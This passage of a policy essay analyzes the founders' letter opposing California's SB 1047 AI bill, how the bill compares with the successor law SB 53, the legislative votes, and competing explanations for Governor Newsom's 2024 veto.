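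The strongest objection on behalf of startups is that the state could change the bill's thresholds starting in 2027. The bill did limit this power, since new thresholds had to reflect scientific literature and accepted standards and target the models posing the greatest risk. Andreessen Horowitz was therefore wrong to say that it had no guardrails. But the June text set no minimum cost for the fine-tuning rule, so the new state office could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold until it covered fairly ordinary companies. The office would have had a respectable reason to do so, because a lower threshold would help publishers of open models by shifting responsibility for changes to whoever made them. That shift would have hurt startups using those models. The final bill limited the problem by covering only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million.

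Critics also objected on competition grounds. Tech Brew (2024) quoted Andreessen Horowitz's Anjney Midha calling the bill "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would bend the rules to suit themselves. Wiener replied that Meta and Google were both opposing it. Their opposition is decent evidence that they hadn't designed the bill for their own benefit, but they surely would have coped with it better than a small rival that trained covered models. The June text did include one rule in favor of small customers, which required developers selling access to a covered model to publish a uniform price schedule and barred them from unlawful price discrimination.

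### Could the bill have covered a search engine?

The founders wrote that a "frontier model" designation could plausibly apply to Google's search algorithm or a social media recommendation system, and that courts could easily extend the bill to "even pedestrian software". Wiener objected that the bill did not use the term "frontier model". The words do appear in its title and in the name of the Frontier Model Division, but none of the bill's duties depended on them.

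The bill defined an AI model broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. A search algorithm arguably does that, and Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill left "outputs", "influence" and "environments" undefined. But a system that met this definition still had to exceed the bill's thresholds for computing power and cost, so a judge could not apply the bill to ordinary software without misreading both. A search engine with a covered language model built into it would be a derivative, but it would not be ordinary software.

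The bill's vagueness was in what it required of covered companies. It did not say how close to certainty a "reasonable assurance" had to be or how many deaths counted as "mass casualties", and it included other harms of "comparable severity" without listing them. The committee's staff wanted further work on the terminology. The founders' argument would have been stronger if they had cited these phrases.

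### Leaving California

According to *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), the founders warned that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent". Their reason was that non-Californian companies "will be free from this burden as written". Wiener called this false because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. He repeated the point in August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), addressed to Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who had criticized the bill.

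Neither description matches the bill's text. The bill defined a developer as a "person" who trains a covered model, and a person as an individual, company or other private group. Those definitions didn't exempt companies from outside California or mention doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz correctly noted that omission, pointed out that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, and concluded that developers could avoid the bill by leaving California.

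That conclusion goes too far. A court would probably have looked for some connection to California, and offering a model to Californians is an obvious one. The ban on releasing a dangerous model would then apply to a Texas company with customers in California as much as to a company in San Francisco. California's power to enforce the duties that came before training, such as having a safety protocol, is much less certain when a Texas company trains its model in Texas. An explicit clause about doing business in California would have helped Wiener's case, though it might not have settled that question.

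Neither side had much evidence about whether companies would leave. *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* reported that the consultancy Encina Advisors, citing uncertainty about liability, forecast that substantial parts of the state's AI-related industries would close or move out. Andreessen Horowitz noted that San Francisco and San Jose had lost tech jobs between 2022 and 2023 and that Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas, neither of which had anything to do with AI regulation. Wiener replied that people had predicted the same exodus over California's privacy law, and that San Francisco had recovered after commentators declared Miami and Austin the new centers of tech. The privacy law example is a little more useful because it at least concerns regulation, though privacy rules differ from rules about training models.

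The firm's most interesting example was Europe, where Meta had said it would withhold a new model, citing European rules, and Apple had said it might delay some AI features, citing a European competition law. This shows that companies sometimes keep products out of places whose rules they dislike. But European law applied to both companies even though they are based in California. The example suggests that Californians might have lost access to some models, but that a laboratory that wanted Californian customers would have had little reason to leave the state.

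### The successor law

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that took effect in January 2026. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the $100 million test. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a startup that has a very expensive model but earns less than that is exempt from most of them. This addresses the complaint about rich startups more directly than SB 1047 did.

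SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047. SB 53 kept the earlier bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster. It is more exact about the casualties that count as a catastrophe. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025), the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses, whereas SB 1047 used the term "mass casualties".

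SB 53 omits the provisions that had most alarmed the open-source community. It has no shutdown requirement, does not ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, and does not require developers to give assurances about versions that other people produce. It also does not let a state office change the computing threshold by regulation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to a tenth of a model's computing cost.

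If Californian companies keep publishing weights and stay in the state under SB 53, that would not show that the founders were wrong about the vetoed SB 1047. Their argument about open source depended on duties that SB 53 leaves out, so they could have expected the same result. A fall in open releases would also be hard to interpret, since a company may keep its weights private simply to make more money from them.

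SB 53 is a slightly better test of whether SB 1047 would have driven companies out of California, because it also defines developers without mentioning the state and leaves companies elsewhere in much the same position as those in it. But publishing a safety framework is a much lighter burden than risking an order not to release a model, so a company that accepts SB 53 might still have moved to avoid SB 1047. An exodus that companies credibly blamed on SB 53 would be more informative, because the stricter SB 1047 would probably have driven out more.

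## How much the letter counted in Newsom's veto

Both houses of the Legislature passed SB 1047 in late August despite the founders' letter, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, 100 days after Politico published the letter. If the letter helped defeat the bill, it did so by influencing Newsom or people he listened to, although the founders had not addressed it to him.

### The votes

The Senate first passed the bill in May, a month before the letter, by 32 votes to 1. Seven senators did not vote, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. In August the Senate approved the Assembly's amendments by 29 votes to 9, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account of the bill's defeat relies mainly on anonymous supporters of the bill.

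Reports differ on the Assembly vote of 28 August. Wiener's office reported 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, while Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported 41 to 9. The lower figure is probably an early tally, since 41 is a bare majority of the Assembly's 80 seats and members can add or change votes later in the day. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) shows several doing so on other bills that evening. The 49 to 15 figure could be off by a vote or so for the same reason, but the bill passed comfortably on any count.

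The bill lost some support in the Senate over the summer, with three fewer senators for it in August than in May and eight more against it. Only two senators did not vote in August, so much of the new opposition probably came from senators who had not voted in May. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) lists two Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, as not voting in committee on 16 May, and both voted no in August. Josh Becker, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, went from yes to no.

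The founders can't take sole credit for these losses. Between the two votes, Wiener rewrote much of the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI, several trade associations and a group of House Democrats campaigned against it. Zoe Lofgren personally contacted state lawmakers before a key vote. The Judiciary Committee's 9-to-1 vote for the bill is a better test of the letter's direct effect, because the founders had addressed the letter to the committee's chairman and the vote came only 11 days after the letter became public.

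Newsom was not following public opinion either. Fortune (2024) reported a YouGov poll in which nearly 80 percent of voters nationally supported the bill. In California, according to Astral Codex Ten, opponents first published a poll with heavily loaded wording, and the two sides then agreed on fairer wording. Californians favored the bill by 62 to 25 percent in the second poll, which is more trustworthy. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said that tech workers supported the bill even more strongly than the general public did. But many respondents had probably never heard of the bill before being polled, and a governor risks little by going against an opinion that voters don't hold strongly.

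### What Newsom said in September

Newsom discussed the bill on 17 September at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, on stage with its chief executive, Marc Benioff. Benioff is the godfather of Newsom's oldest child, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," Newsom said of AI, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that he also worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community".

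Newsom made a different main argument in his veto message, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024). He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that any regulation should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are likely to develop.

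The founders' arguments compare with Newsom's as follows:

| The founders in June | Newsom in September |
|---|---|
| The bill threatened California's technology economy. | He made the same point at Dreamforce and, more mildly, in the veto message. |
| It could amount to a ban on open-source AI. | He raised a "chilling effect" at Dreamforce but did not mention open source in the message. |
| The 10^26 threshold might say little about how dangerous a model was. | He agreed, and made this his main objection, but worried that the bill left out dangerous small models. |
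| People who misuse a model should be responsible, rather than its developer. | He partly agreed. He wanted rules to consider how systems are used, and "severe consequences for bad actors". |
| Judges might apply the bill to ordinary software. | He made a related complaint, that it covered "even the most basic functions" of large systems. |
| Talent and companies would leave. | He noted that California had 32 of the 50 leading AI companies, but did not predict that any would leave. |
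| Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. | He did not mention this. |

Newsom and the founders both distrusted the bill's threshold. The founders wanted fewer duties on developers, but Newsom's reasoning, taken at face value, would extend duties to developers of smaller models, including some startups.

Astral Codex Ten wrote that the constituency for rejecting the bill as too soft on small models was "zero". That is a little unfair, since the Assembly committee's staff had also thought that models below the threshold might one day be dangerous. One of the blog's sources offered a kinder reading, in which Newsom wanted to regulate the applications of AI rather than the models, which is close to the founders' own principle. The blog replied that such a rule would do little about bioterrorism, because terrorists who adapt an open model are unlikely to comply with California's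 regulations.

A better reason to doubt that the threshold decided the veto is that a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold to single out large models. He may have changed his mind, or he may have found the threshold acceptable in a milder bill.

Newsom's silence about jail is only weak evidence that the founders' jail claim had no effect, because Wiener had removed the criminal penalty for perjury in August, the month before the veto. If the claim did have an effect, it was probably on the bill's text and reputation earlier in the summer. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that the bill became a lightning rod partly because early versions contained "arguably extraneous provisions such as perjury penalties". The founders helped draw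 attention to that provision, but Newsom had one less reason to veto the bill once Wiener had removed it.

On the remaining topics, innovation and open source, Newsom sounded most like the founders, but he also sounded like many other people. *Open Letter*, a later appeal to the governor, warned that SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a "chilling effect" on investment. It was still gaining signatories on 16 September, the day before Newsom spoke of a "chilling effect" on open source at Dreamforce. This is a closer match, in both wording and date, than anything quoted from the founders' letter. However, Tan had spoken of "an intense chilling effect" in the summer, and lobbyists have used the phrase against regulation of all kinds for decades. The wording alone doesn't show where Newsom got the idea, or whether he got it from anyone else.

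### Rival explanations of the veto

Politico's account of the veto, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, appeared within days and called the decision one of Newsom's least surprising of the year. It reported that he already saw the tech industry as a pillar of the state's economy and tax revenue, and had used similar arguments against a bill restricting self-driving trucks. Critics of SB 1047 had failed to stop it in the Legislature and increasingly put their hopes in Newsom.

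Politico named Tan, Marc Andreessen and Ron Conway as three wealthy venture capitalists who fought the bill. Conway, an early investor in many Silicon Valley companies, had supported both Newsom and Wiener. Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, and some opponents hired lobbying firms whose principals had ties to Newsom. Politico's account of the campaign mentioned the July event at Y Combinator, where founders questioned Wiener, but not the founders' letter.

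The same article credited House Democrats from the San Francisco Bay Area with a large role. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, and a few days before the Democratic convention that month she wrote to Newsom that the bill had "very little public safety benefit" and that he should veto it. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, issued a statement on 13 August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited both of them when it wrote to Newsom against the bill.

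Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who was close to Newsom, also opposed the bill. She gave its opponents political support within his own party that no investor could. Politico reported that many people saw her opposition as an attempt to weaken Wiener, who hoped to succeed her in Congress and might have faced her daughter in the race. She publicly praised Newsom less than an hour after the veto.

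The bill's supporters told Astral Codex Ten that the veto came down to political favors, naming Conway first. When Newsom faced a recall election in 2021, Conway helped organize the tech industry behind him and gave $200,000 to the campaign to keep him in office. Astral Codex Ten wrote that "something vaguely similar" probably applied to Tan and to the investor Reid Hoffman, but gave no comparable evidence about either. It also said that it did not fully understand why Conway opposed the bill.

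These sources had lost the fight and spoke anonymously, so their ranking is hardly neutral. But two less partisan people gave Politico partly similar explanations, which didn't depend on Newsom owing anyone a favor. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, said Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organized local opposition, especially from an industry the state depends on for income tax. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who had worked for Wiener, pointed to Newsom's possible run for president and the risk of angering donors.

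Of the accounts of the veto, Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* gives the letter the most attention. The AI newsletter blamed the veto on a campaign that Andreessen Horowitz led with "outright lies". Its examples included the jail claim and the firm's own statements. It also reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and confidant of Newsom. Astral Codex Ten agreed that the firm's campaign was the most public and confrontational, but doubted that the firm had the most political influence.

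Transformer gives better evidence that the campaign spread falsehoods than that those falsehoods had an effect. It accused Lofgren, Khanna and other Democrats of repeating distortions, but its example was a claim about missing government guidance, not the founders' claim about jail for perjury. It explained Newsom's veto by pointing to donors and his presidential ambitions. Newsom could have vetoed the bill out of fear of donors without believing, or even hearing, the perjury claim.

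One false or exaggerated argument visibly reached politicians close to Newsom. The Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li wrote in a Fortune op-ed that the bill's kill switch would devastate open-source AI. According to a passage that Astral Codex Ten quoted, both the House Democrats' letter and Pelosi's statement prominently cited Li. The founders had made much the same claim earlier, in June, but Pelosi cited a famous scientist, and nothing suggests that Li took the argument from the founders.

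On the day of the veto, Newsom named Li as one of three academics who would help the state develop new safeguards, along with Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Teri Olle of Economic Security California, one of the bill's sponsors, found it ironic that he had chosen an outspoken opponent of the bill. Li answered that developing safeguards requires the experts who build AI, including people from startups.

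Supporters of the veto thought Newsom had simply judged a bad bill correctly. Andrew Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that the bill would have hurt innovation "without making anyone safer", and thanked the experts, engineers and activists who had fought it. The California Chamber of Commerce said in a statement that efforts to promote AI safety were critical but that SB 1047 "missed the mark in key ways".

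The case for this view is stronger than the bill's supporters allowed. Newsom had signed over a dozen other AI bills in the preceding 30 days. In the veto message he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing. OpenAI had urged him to leave the matter to the federal government, so he rejected one of the industry's main arguments even though he gave it the veto it wanted.

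But the bill Newsom vetoed was much milder than the one the founders had attacked. Wiener had softened the perjury and enforcement provisions and, KQED reported, dropped the planned oversight division. The scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, told KQED that the bill's remaining value was mostly symbolic. If specific flaws had been the main obstacle, the amendments should have made Newsom more willing to sign. Perhaps they did, but he had been more opposed at the start than anyone outside his office knew.

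Kohler and Klaus focused on how to improve future debates and did not try to settle why Newsom vetoed the bill. They wanted opponents of regulation to state how likely and how severe they thought the harms were, and supporters to state how far they would restrict AI development to prevent them. They also thought that both sides had paid too little attention to existing tort law, and that future debates should be less about whether to impose liability and more about what careful development requires. The founders' letter is an example of this inattention to tort law, since the founders wrote as though developers had no duty of care until the bill created one.

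### Arguments, signatures and Tan

The letter could have influenced Newsom through its arguments, through the number of founders who signed it, or by adding to Tan's political influence. There is little evidence that its arguments influenced him. Newsom shared some of the founders' concerns, but he had held the broadest of them for years and could have heard the others from dozens of people in August and September. None of the accounts of the veto reports that he read the letter. The letter's most distinctive argument, about jail, did not apply to the version of the bill that reached him.

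The signatures are a more plausible influence. A bill's supporters can dismiss Meta and Google as giant companies protecting their profits, but that is harder to do with about 140 startups. The letter, which came before most of the opposition from Congress, gave reporters and politicians an early sign that opposition went beyond the largest companies. Cutler's remark about "organized local opposition" fits this explanation, although she did not mention the letter. Newsom's concern at Dreamforce for the open-source community also fits, because it would have sounded odd if only the largest companies had complained.

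However, this evidence is circumstantial. Newsom did not mention startups in his veto message, and people who worked in AI were divided. Employees of leading AI companies had told him that the bill's requirements were "feasible and appropriate", according to Transformer. With the founders opposed, Newsom could have cited people in AI whether he signed or vetoed the bill.

Tan had some political standing. Politico called him a combative and key figure in the conflicts among San Francisco's Democrats, and reported that he thanked Newsom after the veto. But his influence was mostly local, and Newsom's known ties to Conway are much stronger. No published account describes a conversation between Tan and Newsom about the bill. Even if they had one, Tan did not need the letter to arrange it, though the letter would have helped him by letting him say that he spoke for more than himself.

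Newsom would very probably have vetoed the bill even if the founders had never written their letter. He would still have heard from Lofgren, Pelosi, Conway, OpenAI, the business associations and Andreessen Horowitz, and he would still have worried about California's lead in AI. But losing almost any other single opponent would very probably not have changed the outcome either, so this doesn't prove that the letter contributed nothing. It was an early part of a campaign that had more opponents than it needed. Pelosi is the most likely exception, because a Democratic governor with national ambitions would have found it harder to veto a bill she supported.

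Despite their dispute over SB 1047, Tan later endorsed Wiener for Congress. In 2026 the two worked together on another bill, SB 1074, which failed when a committee split 3 to 3.
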